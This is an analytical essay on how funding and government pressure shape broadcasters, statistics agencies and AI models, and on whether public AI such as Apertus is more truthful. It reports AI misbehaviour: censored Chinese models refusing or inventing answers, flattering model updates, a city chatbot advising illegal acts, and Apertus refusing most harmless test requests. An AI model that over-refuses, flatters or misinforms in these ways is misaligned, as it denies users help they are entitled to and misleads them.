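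These powers can matter even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose a broadcaster receives £1 billion a year under a ten-year settlement, and its managers think that investigating a minister would raise the chance of a 5% cut by one percentage point. The expected loss over the ten years is £5 million, probably far more than the programme costs to make. A cautious manager might drop the idea before anyone in government hears of it.

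### What it costs to buy silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, model political capture as a bargain. Several news outlets have proof that the government is incompetent or dishonest. The government can offer each outlet money or a favour, such as a helpful regulation, to keep quiet. If any outlet publishes, voters learn the truth and remove the government.

Let r be the value of re-election to the government, n the number of outlets and a the income an outlet would earn if it were the only one with the story. Giving an outlet a favour worth £1 costs the government £τ, which is more than £1 because the government may have to disguise the favour or risk prosecution.

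If every outlet published, they would share the audience and each would earn only a/n. It might seem that the government could pay each outlet that much, so that silencing ten would cost no more than silencing two. But an outlet that expects its rivals to stay silent could publish and take the whole audience, so it will refuse anything less than a. The total cost is n × τ × a, and the government can buy silence only when

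n ≤ r / (τa).

If re-election is worth £100 million, a is £10 million and τ is 2, silencing each outlet costs £20 million, so the government can afford to silence five but not six.

Peru came close to this in the 1990s. Besley and Prat cite research on the records of its intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, who paid the media about 100 times as much as he paid judges and politicians. He hadn't bribed Canal N, a small cable channel, and in September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman. President Alberto Fujimori's government fell about two months later.

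Public funding can make it cheaper for a government to silence an outlet. A ministry can reward a state-owned outlet openly through its budget, which lowers τ. An outlet whose income doesn't depend on its audience also has less to gain from a scoop, which lowers a. If τ were 1 and a were £2 million, the same government could afford to silence 50 outlets. Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the easiest to influence unless their governance protects them, and they cite the BBC as an example of such protection.

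They also compared 88 countries. Where the state had at least 30% of the newspaper market, the country's leader had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher in those countries. They warn against reading these figures as cause and effect, since a leader who has ruled for decades has had a long time to acquire newspapers.

In this model, one honest outlet is enough because its story reaches every voter, whereas a truthful chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked. The model also assumes that the government has to offer outlets something. A government that can close an outlet doesn't need to pay it, so having many outlets offers much less protection.

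### Italian television after 2001

In Italy's 2001 election, a centre-right coalition led by Silvio Berlusconi, who already owned the main private television network, took power from the centre-left. The ruling coalition also largely controlled the public broadcaster, RAI. In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, Durante and Knight (2012) measured how much time news programmes gave to politicians from each side before and after the change, and found that public television news moved to the right.

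Airtime is an imperfect measure of bias. Ministers make more news than opposition politicians, so some of the shift could have happened even at an independent broadcaster.

In response to the change, viewers on the right became more likely to watch public channels, which were still to the left of Berlusconi's private ones. Viewers on the left switched from the main public channel to another that the left had controlled throughout. Durante and Knight estimate that this switching offset a significant part of the move to the right.

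Left-leaning viewers could stay with public television because the parties had divided its channels among themselves. If there had been only one public channel, they would have had to accept the new coverage or stop watching. Counting outlets can also mislead, because Berlusconi had influence over both the public and private networks even though they had different legal owners.

### The end of US federal funding

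Since the 1970s, the US Congress had funded public broadcasting two years in advance, partly to protect it from annual political fights. The money went to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit that passed most of it to local stations. In July 2025 Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two fiscal years. The corporation began closing down in August, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026.

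President Donald Trump had called for an end to the funding in an executive order that May. In it, he accused the national broadcasters NPR and PBS of bias, and argued that Americans now had plenty of other news sources and that government money made journalists look less independent. Uri Berliner had criticized NPR while he was a senior editor there, writing in 2024 that he had found 87 registered Democrats and no Republicans in its Washington editorial jobs.

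NPR and PBS denied the charge of bias and sued over the executive order, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by punishing them for their journalism. Berliner's count is a fair reason to look for slant, but it doesn't measure slant. The cut was a poor way to correct national coverage because NPR received only about 1% of its income directly from federal sources, while some small rural stations depended on federal money for much of their budgets.

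### The BBC's disputes

Trump has also put pressure on the BBC. A BBC documentary about him spliced together quotes from different parts of his speech on 6 January 2021, which made him seem to directly urge violence before the attack on the US Capitol. According to the Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026), the BBC apologised for the edit, and its head and top news executive both resigned. Trump sued for $10 billion. In November 2026 a judge allowed his defamation claim to proceed, without ruling on its merits, and dismissed a second claim about unfair business practices. The BBC denies defaming him.

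Every word in the clip was Trump's, but the edit was misleading. Critics, including a former BBC adviser on editorial standards, saw it as part of a wider pattern of bias. Deborah Turness, the news chief who resigned, accepted that the BBC had made mistakes but denied that it was institutionally biased.

Accountability for a real error can be hard to tell apart from punishment for unwelcome coverage, since both produce apologies and resignations. A useful test is whether an equally bad edit in the politician's favour would have brought the same penalty. A $10 billion lawsuit from the person who disliked the edit clearly fails this test, but an independent regulator that treated both kinds of error the same way would pass.

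The dispute came just as the UK government was starting to review the BBC's Charter. The government's *Britain's Story* (2025) strongly supports the BBC but refers to "serious editorial and operational failings", which it says the BBC has acknowledged and begun to address. It reports that trust in BBC News had fallen by 15 percentage points since 2018, although other news providers had seen similar declines. Licence fee income had fallen by more than 30% in real terms over a decade.

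Critics of the government think the BBC Charter review itself shows political pressure. In *A blueprint for permanent decline*, Chivers (2026) objects to the government's direct control over appointments, the licence fee and the Charter. The government has said it will consider its role in board appointments. A committee of MPs went further and called for an end to political appointments to the board (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026). The committee also wants a permanent Charter, according to Cooper-Fiske (2026) in *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV*.

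A permanent Charter would remove the deadline that gives ministers much of their leverage, but it would also remove a regular occasion for the public to demand changes. It wouldn't protect the BBC's income if ministers still set the licence fee. At the end of November 2026, with 13 months of the current Charter left, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the government hadn't decided how to update the fee (Hibbs, 2026: *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"*).

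### A hurricane and a jobs report

Government agencies that publish forecasts and statistics face similar pressure, even though outsiders can check much of their work.

On 1 September 2019, Trump tweeted that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, among other states, harder than expected. The National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, soon tweeted that the hurricane would not affect the state. Five days later the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office for speaking in absolute terms.

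NOAA's statement was partly justified, because forecasts had given parts of Alabama a small chance of tropical-storm winds and "no impacts" ruled that out. But NOAA didn't mention how small the chance was, and by then people already knew that the storm had missed the state. Readers could easily have concluded that the president had been right and the forecasters wrong.

The Commerce Department's inspector general later found that the statement resulted from White House pressure applied through the department. An independent panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. Jacobs received a light penalty, and Trump later nominated him to run NOAA permanently. The Senate confirmed him in October 2025.

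The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 1 August 2025 that the United States had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

The White House argued that such large revisions called for new leadership. Fewer people and businesses were answering the surveys, which was a real concern. But the bureau revises its first estimates mainly because some employers reply late, and the commissioner doesn't calculate the figures. Punishing statisticians for correcting early estimates discourages them from making further corrections.

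The bureau doesn't seem to have given in immediately. In its next monthly report, it estimated a gain of just 22,000 jobs in August and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000. Career staff produced those numbers using a published method that many economists understand, so a commissioner who wanted to alter them would have needed many people to cooperate or stay quiet.

### Chinese rules and private AI companies

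Governments can put political pressure on companies they neither own nor fund. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Baidu, which makes Ernie Bot, sells shares to investors. Both must follow China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require systems to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. AI services offered to the public must pass a security assessment before release if they could influence opinion.

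In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events that China had censored on social media. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

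| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

BaiChuan's 8% is similar to the American figures, but the model refused most of the questions and so had fewer chances to be wrong. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate. The same calculation gives about a third for DeepSeek.

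Some of the inaccurate responses left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model said that the government managed the internet lawfully but didn't mention the system that blocks foreign websites. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but someone who has never heard of Liu may believe the invented biography.

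Government rules may not be the only cause. Chinese models learn from Chinese text shaped by decades of censorship, and Chinese customers may want different things. Pan and Xu tested these explanations by asking the questions in English too. The models refused somewhat less often in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. The difference between the two groups was also far smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if Chinese models are simply weaker or their users generally prefer caution.

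The version of ChatGLM tested came out before the rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the three later Chinese models. This is a further clue that regulation may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain the difference, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. The models date from 2023 and 2025, so the exact rates may have changed.

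The rules can also affect harmless answers. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes compliance as a complex challenge for AI services. A company that risks a fine for a forbidden answer but nothing for a needless refusal has good reason to refuse too much.

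By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered with China's regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. In Besley and Prat's model, silencing that many outlets would be enormously expensive. China's government instead sets one rule for all providers, and the companies bear most of the cost of following it.

Governments can also influence models made abroad. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found material from Chinese state-coordinated media in a widely used training dataset. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media 3% to nearly 10% of the time. The models had probably seen the material in training, but a model that can complete a slogan won't necessarily repeat its message when asked about politics.

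The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested whether models would write flyers and poems criticising political targets in different jurisdictions. It suggests that applications built on many major models may inadvertently spread some governments' limits on speech. A model that helps people criticise some governments and not others gives its users a slanted service, even though a refusal isn't a false statement. Democratic governments also have influence, including through purchasing rules such as the US requirements on ideological neutrality.

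### Protections and how well they have held

Funding a source for several years at a time prevents a minister from punishing one report in the next budget. American public broadcasting survived repeated attempts to end its funding, including Trump's first-term proposals, but support from both parties in Congress may have mattered more than being funded two years in advance. When that support failed, a narrow majority took the money back. The BBC's income also shrank despite its long Charter.

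Germany has gone further by having an independent commission calculate how much money the public broadcasters need. The states are supposed to approve a fee that covers it. When the state of Saxony-Anhalt blocked an increase in 2020, the broadcasters went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ordered the increase in 2021. This is better evidence of protection than a promise in a charter, because it worked against a government that was resisting it. But the system still depends on politicians' cooperation, and the states failed to approve the next recommended increase on time.

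An arm's-length board can protect editors if no single government can appoint all its members. Soroka and colleagues found a link between broadcasters' legal independence and viewers' knowledge, which is consistent with this, but countries with strong legal protections may also have politicians who would interfere less anyway. Staggered fixed terms and having several bodies choose the members should help, because a new government would then need years to replace the whole board.

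Publishing methods and data makes the results of government pressure easier to detect, though it doesn't prevent the pressure. Anyone could compare NOAA's statement with the hurricane forecasts it referred to, and economists can compare official job figures with private payroll data.

Outsiders can do the same with AI models if they can ask several of them the same questions. Pan and Xu published all 145 of their questions, so anyone can put them to a newer model. Testing a publicly funded model would also require questions that embarrass the government paying for it, and someone outside that government should write them.

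## Are public and nonprofit AI systems more truthful?

A provider without owners seeking a profit has fewer reasons to mislead its users, which is partly why several writers have proposed publicly built AI. Switzerland, the European Union and an American nonprofit have since funded such models. Their developers have published results on factual accuracy and on admitting ignorance, but there is much less evidence on whether the models flatter people.

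### The case for public AI

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, wrote that advertising gives a search engine an incentive to return poor results. They thought it crucial to have a competitive search engine "in the academic realm". Google later sold adverts, first in clearly marked boxes and then mixed in with the results.

The security expert Bruce Schneier retells this story on his blog, Schneier on Security, and expects chatbots to follow the same course. His post *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* calls today's online services double agents, because people treat them as their own agents while the services work for their corporate owners. A chatbot might recommend an airline because it suits the traveller or because the airline paid. Schneier thinks chatbots will be worse than search engines in this respect, since people readily trust something that talks like a person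 and knows their habits.

His remedy is open-source models that the large technology companies neither own nor control. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* proposes that the US government fund such models to coexist with private ones and set a baseline for price and quality. Other advocates think of AI as infrastructure. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* compares AI to highways, libraries and the BBC.

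In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) distinguish public AI from public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nathan Sanders and Schneier object that a government with a large stake would gain whenever those companies grew, and so might relax the rules that protect users. They point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but hasn't made them greener. They would rather have public institutions build models that private companies must match or beat to win business.

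Their main example is Switzerland's Apertus. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but they rate it far higher on transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU rules.

The argument that public AI is more truthful is strong where a third party pays to influence the answer. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, every model promoted sponsored books when told to, so it matters whether the owner has sponsors to please. The argument is weaker on flattery, because a public provider may also want to give popular answers. Openness helps outsiders look for a slant, though Schneier himself warns that someone could tamper with a model in ways its training data wouldn't reveal.

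Public AI can also discipline private companies, but only if people might switch to it. Sara Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the model was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. Downloads count copies of the model's files, so they aren't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly users, but Apertus is clearly a small rival.

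### What a ban on profits can do

The standard economic argument for trusting nonprofits comes from Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Hansmann considered cases where buyers can't judge the quality of a good, which he called contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of a donation for famine relief abroad. A company could keep most of the money, and the donor would never know. A nonprofit's managers can't take the profits, so they gain less from cheating and the donor has more reason to trust them. AI answers are often hard to judge in the same way.

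Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned the idea into a formal model. A simplified version shows how it works. Let x be how far a provider shades the quality of its service, from 0 to 10, in ways that customers can't see. Suppose shading saves 10x − x²/2 in costs and troubles the founder's conscience by 4x. An owner who can pocket the savings will choose the x that maximises

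(10x − x²/2) − 4x,

which is 6. A nonprofit's founder has to enjoy the savings indirectly, perhaps as a nicer office. If £1 spent that way is worth only 50p to the founder, the founder will maximise

0.5 × (10x − x²/2) − 4x,

and choose an x of 2.

Customers can anticipate shading even though they can't see it. Suppose an unshaded service would earn 100, and customers pay 15 less for each point of shading they expect. The for-profit owner shades by 6 points, which loses 90 in revenue and saves 42 in costs. Guilt takes away the equivalent of another 24, leaving 28. The nonprofit shades by 2 points, losing 30 and saving 18, so it has 88 to spend. That spending is worth 44 to the founder, or 36 after subtracting guilt. A completely selfish founder could therefore prefer nonprofit status even without a tax advantage, as Glaeser and Shleifer show. If customers cared less about hidden quality and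 paid only 5 less per point, the for-profit owner would do better, ending up with 88 compared with 46 for the nonprofit founder.

The nonprofit's advantage in this example depends on the founder's conscience. A founder who felt no discomfort would choose an x of 10 in either kind of organisation, because 50p is better than nothing. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds, more broadly, that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It argues that it is a mistake to compare what the two kinds of manager gain from cheating. That seems right, because each manager weighs the gain against what they could lose. If a nonprofit's managers also lose less if caught, perhaps because they own no shares that would fall in value, they may be just as willing to cheat.

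*Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2014) describes a model in which customers punish apparently poor quality by buying less. If the punishment is strong enough, nonprofits and for-profits supply the same expected quality. By that reasoning, nonprofit status should matter little for computer code, which users can run and reject if it fails, and more for advice whose faults users never discover.

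What the ban on distributing profits protects also depends on who pays the nonprofit. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that Hansmann's reasoning applies to organisations that serve donors and confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. A ministry or foundation that pays for a language model will read almost none of its answers. Because of the ban, the funder can be confident that nobody will pocket the grant, but the ban gives the public no assurance that the answers are true.

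The ban also doesn't stop a nonprofit from pleasing people to win users or grants. In a commentary on Glaeser and Shleifer, SIOE, a society of institutional economists, notes that weak profit incentives give managers less reason to keep spending down. An AI laboratory that uses its money less efficiently may end up with a weaker model that makes more honest mistakes.

### How the public models learned to answer

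The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) supported the first version of Apertus with a grant. According to CSCS (2026), the centre and the federal institutes ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It comes with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Public money paid for Apertus 1.5's training, but commercial models helped write many of the examples it learned from. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe first training the model on 3.7 million written examples of good answers, alongside images and speech. Models from Alibaba, Google and the Chinese companies Moonshot and MiniMax wrote some of the reasoning in those examples. An OpenAI model rewrote the responses to safety questions after the team found that the originals refused harmless requests and sometimes answered dangerous ones.

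The team then trained Apertus on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. No paying users took part in the preference training that followed. For the larger model, 24 other models wrote answers, and Alibaba's Qwen scored each answer for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. The team averaged the four scores and trained Apertus to prefer the best answer to the worst.

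In a further stage for both sizes, Apertus wrote several answers to each question, and a smaller Qwen model judged them on helpfulness alone. The smaller Apertus had only this stage, so its preference training never included a separate score for truthfulness. Xu and colleagues explain that the four scores were highly correlated. Using one score is a reasonable way to save computing time, but two scores can agree on most questions and still differ when a user holds a false belief, which is when sycophancy matters.

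This training also produced the kind of gain a company would want. On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI model (here one from OpenAI) picks the better of two answers, the larger Apertus model won 25.9% of its comparisons before preference training and 59.4% afterwards. A public laboratory can want people to prefer its model as much as a company does, even if it earns nothing when they do.

Apertus also has a published charter of values. The team trained the smaller model on it by having Qwen criticise answers using the charter. It skipped this stage for the larger model because early attempts made it worse at mathematics, which the team later traced to a configuration error. Users can read the charter and see how the team applied it, although this doesn't prove that the model follows it.

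Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reported that the Apertus researchers will receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton. Their feedback could expose mistakes that laboratory tests miss, but using it as a training reward would carry the same risk as training a commercial chatbot on its customers' ratings.

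The Allen Institute for AI, the American nonprofit behind OLMo, relies on philanthropic money and grants, including those from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia. It also used output from commercial models to train OLMo 3. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), about 302,000 of the roughly 2.1 million examples used to teach OLMo 3 to answer came from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. The preference data included pairs of answers that an OpenAI model had judged, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that these worked significantly better than the previous version's data. It also reports that performance peaked and then fell as preference training continued, with the peak coming at different points for different tasks.

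A group of European universities and companies built EuroLLM with EU funding and time on European public supercomputers. Its versions have 9 billion and 22 billion parameters. Its training collection, EuroBlocks, includes conversations written by AI models. The EU is also helping to fund a larger project, OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million.

This borrowing makes it harder to use these models to study the effects of funding. If a commercial model used as a judge rates agreeable answers slightly higher, a public model trained on its ratings may learn to give such answers. Nobody has shown that this happened to Apertus or OLMo. But if they were found to be as sycophantic as commercial models, that wouldn't show that public funding makes no difference, because part of their training came from commercial models.

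The developers of Apertus and OLMo publish the training data and saved copies of the models from successive stages of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) used those copies to track how training after the text-prediction stage changed the models. Researchers could measure sycophancy at each stage in the same way, which they can't do with a closed commercial model.

### Misconceptions, guesses and refusals

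Xu and colleagues tested Apertus alongside other models that anyone can download. TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning with difficult multiple-choice questions. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model | Developer | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 (32 billion parameters) | Allen Institute | 68.8% | 66.0% |
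| Apertus 1.5 (70 billion) | Swiss public institutions | 67.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | Meta | 66.2% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | Google | 64.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | Alibaba | 64.1% | 81.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 (30 billion) | Nvidia | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| EuroLLM (22 billion) | EU-funded group | 56.3% | 49.1% |

OLMo and Apertus scored higher than Gemma and Qwen on TruthfulQA, but far lower on MMLU-Pro. That is mildly encouraging for public AI, since it suggests a model can avoid popular myths without being the most capable. But the leads are small, and EuroLLM came last. On a multilingual version of TruthfulQA, Apertus scored 56.9%, Gemma 56.3% and OLMo 53.8%.

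The Apertus team ran these tests itself, and TruthfulQA wasn't one of the six tests it set aside during development as an independent check. TruthfulQA's questions have also been public for years, so they may have been in any of these models' training data. The test also doesn't include users who insist on a wrong answer, so a model could score well and still agree with someone who says that vitamin C cured their cold.

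Xu and colleagues also measured how often Apertus declines a question instead of answering it wrongly. The larger model answered 23.3% of one set of short factual questions correctly, answered 59.6% wrongly and declined 17.1%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 78% of the questions it didn't get right. The figure for the previous version was about 74%, so the new one was no more likely to decline a question about real people and things instead of giving a wrong answer.

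The larger model did improve on questions about invented things, declining to answer 87.9% of them, up from 61.5% for its predecessor. It may be easier to recognise an unfamiliar name than to recognise a gap in one's knowledge of a familiar one. Gaps in knowledge of real things are probably more dangerous to ordinary users, who are more likely to ask about a real medicine than an imaginary one.

Apertus also became more cautious in a less useful way, by refusing many more requests. On a test of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the larger model refused 2.9% before the later training stages and 67.6% after them. Some of those requests deserved a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the final figure. Evidently, a model can learn to refuse many requests without learning to say "I don't know" when it should.

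None of this compares sycophancy in public and commercial models, and there appears to be no published study that does so fairly. A fair study would test models of similar size and skill with the same user objections, including some that are correct, to distinguish truthfulness from stubbornness. Because laboratories also differ in staff, budget and training methods, researchers would need many models of each kind to isolate the effect of ownership, and only a handful of serious public models exist.

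### Commercial models differ widely from one another

Comparisons among commercial models show how little we can infer from a single public model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easier to think of as a guess rate. It is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

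In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis published these rates for four leading models:

| Model | Company | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |

All three companies depend on customers, yet the highest guess rate is about 15 times the lowest. Rates can also vary within a company, as they do between Google's two models. A public model with a guess rate of 30% would guess less often than two of these models and more often than the other two, so we would learn almost nothing about public funding.

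One company's rate can also change greatly in a year. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* put the rate for Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, at 88%. Google's rate later fell to 4%. Some easy questions were removed from the test in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Google remained an advertising company throughout, so changes its engineers made to the models must have affected the rate more than its source of revenue did.

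Apertus's 78% comes from different questions and a much smaller model than the leading companies' figures, so it doesn't belong in the same table. A low guess rate can also be misleading on its own. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The guess rate needs context because a model with a better rate can still give more wrong answers. Suppose one model knows the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 15 of the other 30, while another knows 20 and guesses wrongly on 16 of the other 80. The second has a much better guess rate, 20% against 50%, but it gives one more wrong answer and 50 fewer right ones. A buyer needs both the guess rate, which is close to a measure of truthfulness because it reflects how a model behaves when it lacks knowledge, and accuracy, which shows how often the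 model will help users.

Ordinary benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so a developer who wants a high score has reason to let the model guess. A university team that hopes to impress a grant panel with its results has this incentive even without a profit motive.

### Companies with a public purpose

The two companies with the highest guess rates in the table are also the two with unusual legal forms. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26% of the shares. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary company.

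Three companies are far too few to show that a public purpose makes models guess more, and a guess rate measures only one behavior among many. In Yu and Rau's comparison, a Claude model was the least sycophantic and a Gemini model was among the most sycophantic. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that a company's legal form guarantees truthfulness.

Hansmann's theory gives little reason to expect such a guarantee either, because a public benefit corporation may still pay profits to its shareholders. In the earlier example, its duty to weigh other people's interests might strengthen the founder's conscience, but it wouldn't make the savings less valuable to the owners.

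The duty is also difficult for outsiders to enforce. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. Users who received misleading answers can't sue on those grounds, although they may have other claims.

A controlling foundation has more power, since it can appoint and remove directors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) groups OpenAI ("for now") and Anthropic with Novo Nordisk, IKEA and Carlsberg as nonprofits that get most of their income from sales. That label fits Anthropic poorly, because its shareholders can receive profits. It fits the OpenAI Foundation better, but the foundation's wealth also grows with the company's value. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the reorganisation, and it plans to spend its wealth on good causes.

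Sanders and Schneier's objection to a sovereign wealth fund also applies here. A charity that wants to cure diseases with money from ChatGPT has a good reason to want ChatGPT to earn more. Its directors could use their control to insist on truthful answers even if that reduced revenue, but they would have to give up some of the charity's work.

### Government chatbots that run on commercial models

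Most government chatbots write their answers with a model that a company has already trained. The public body that provides the chatbot chooses the documents it searches, writes its instructions and decides when it is good enough to release.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services. In March 2024 The Markup, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. According to its answers, landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, all of which were illegal in New York.

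Each answer would also probably have pleased the business owner, but that doesn't establish sycophancy. In much of the United States, landlords may refuse vouchers and shops may refuse cash, so the model might simply have repeated what is true elsewhere. The answer about tips is harder to explain this way, because federal law forbids employers from keeping them. The reporters looked for serious mistakes and didn't draw a random sample, so their findings don't give an error rate.

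The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. The city had no customers to lose, and business owners had no other official chatbot to use. Press criticism therefore changed the service less than it might have at a company whose subscribers could leave.

Britain was more careful with GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the government's website. The Government Digital Service ran a pilot with OpenAI's technology in late 2023 and published the results in January 2024. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts who checked the answers found that they fell short of the accuracy GOV.UK requires and that the chatbot had made things up in a few cases.

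The service didn't treat those ratings as enough reason to release the chatbot to everyone, and kept working on it. OpenAI, by contrast, released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts. A government department can delay a release because no competitor will take its users in the meantime. New York's experience shows that public bodies don't always use this freedom well.

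The British pilot also found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. A public provider's good reputation can therefore make its mistakes more harmful. Someone who would double-check a tax answer from a commercial chatbot may act on the same answer from a government chatbot without checking it.

A chatbot in Zurich comes closer to a fair comparison of public and commercial models. ZueriCityGPT answers questions about the city. Its main version runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and an open-source version runs on Apertus 1.5. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* describes first impressions of the two versions, which draw on the same knowledge base. Sharing a knowledge base reduces the advantage of a model that has memorised more facts, but it doesn't remove differences in skill.

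Researchers could use this arrangement to test for sycophancy. They could ask both versions whether a resident needs a permit for a garden shed, then ask again with the resident adding, "I'm fairly sure I don't." They could check the replies against the city's rules and measure how far each model's answer shifted toward the resident's view.

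## What government contracts now require

A government that runs a chatbot on a company's model can require accuracy in the contract. The United States has unusually detailed rules for this, nearly all from the past year. The rules entitle agencies to many documents and some tests, but rarely require anyone to measure how often a model is right or to pay more for one that is right more often.

### The White House memo

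In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo usually called M-26-04, sets out how federal agencies must follow the order when they buy language models.

The order has two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This principle is close to truthfulness in the broad sense. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires that a model not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Its developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

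Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a card describing the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these has to include an accuracy score. The cards often contain test results, but the developer usually chooses the tests. Large AI companies already publish most of this material.

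An agency can request further disclosures if it thinks the planned use justifies them. These include the model's standing instructions for handling contradictory information and its scores for honesty and accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The scores would be useful to an agency buying a chatbot to answer questions about veterans' benefits, since people often leave out facts that affect what they are owed. A model might answer complete questions very well but guess when it should ask for missing facts.

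Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems more serious, because a vendor that picks its own tests can choose flattering ones. Existing contracts should eventually include the new terms, because agencies are supposed to add them, where practicable, before extending a contract.

The memo also says agencies should make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the requirements are mostly for information, so a vendor can meet them by disclosing a poor accuracy score. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo doesn't prohibit agencies from buying any particular model.

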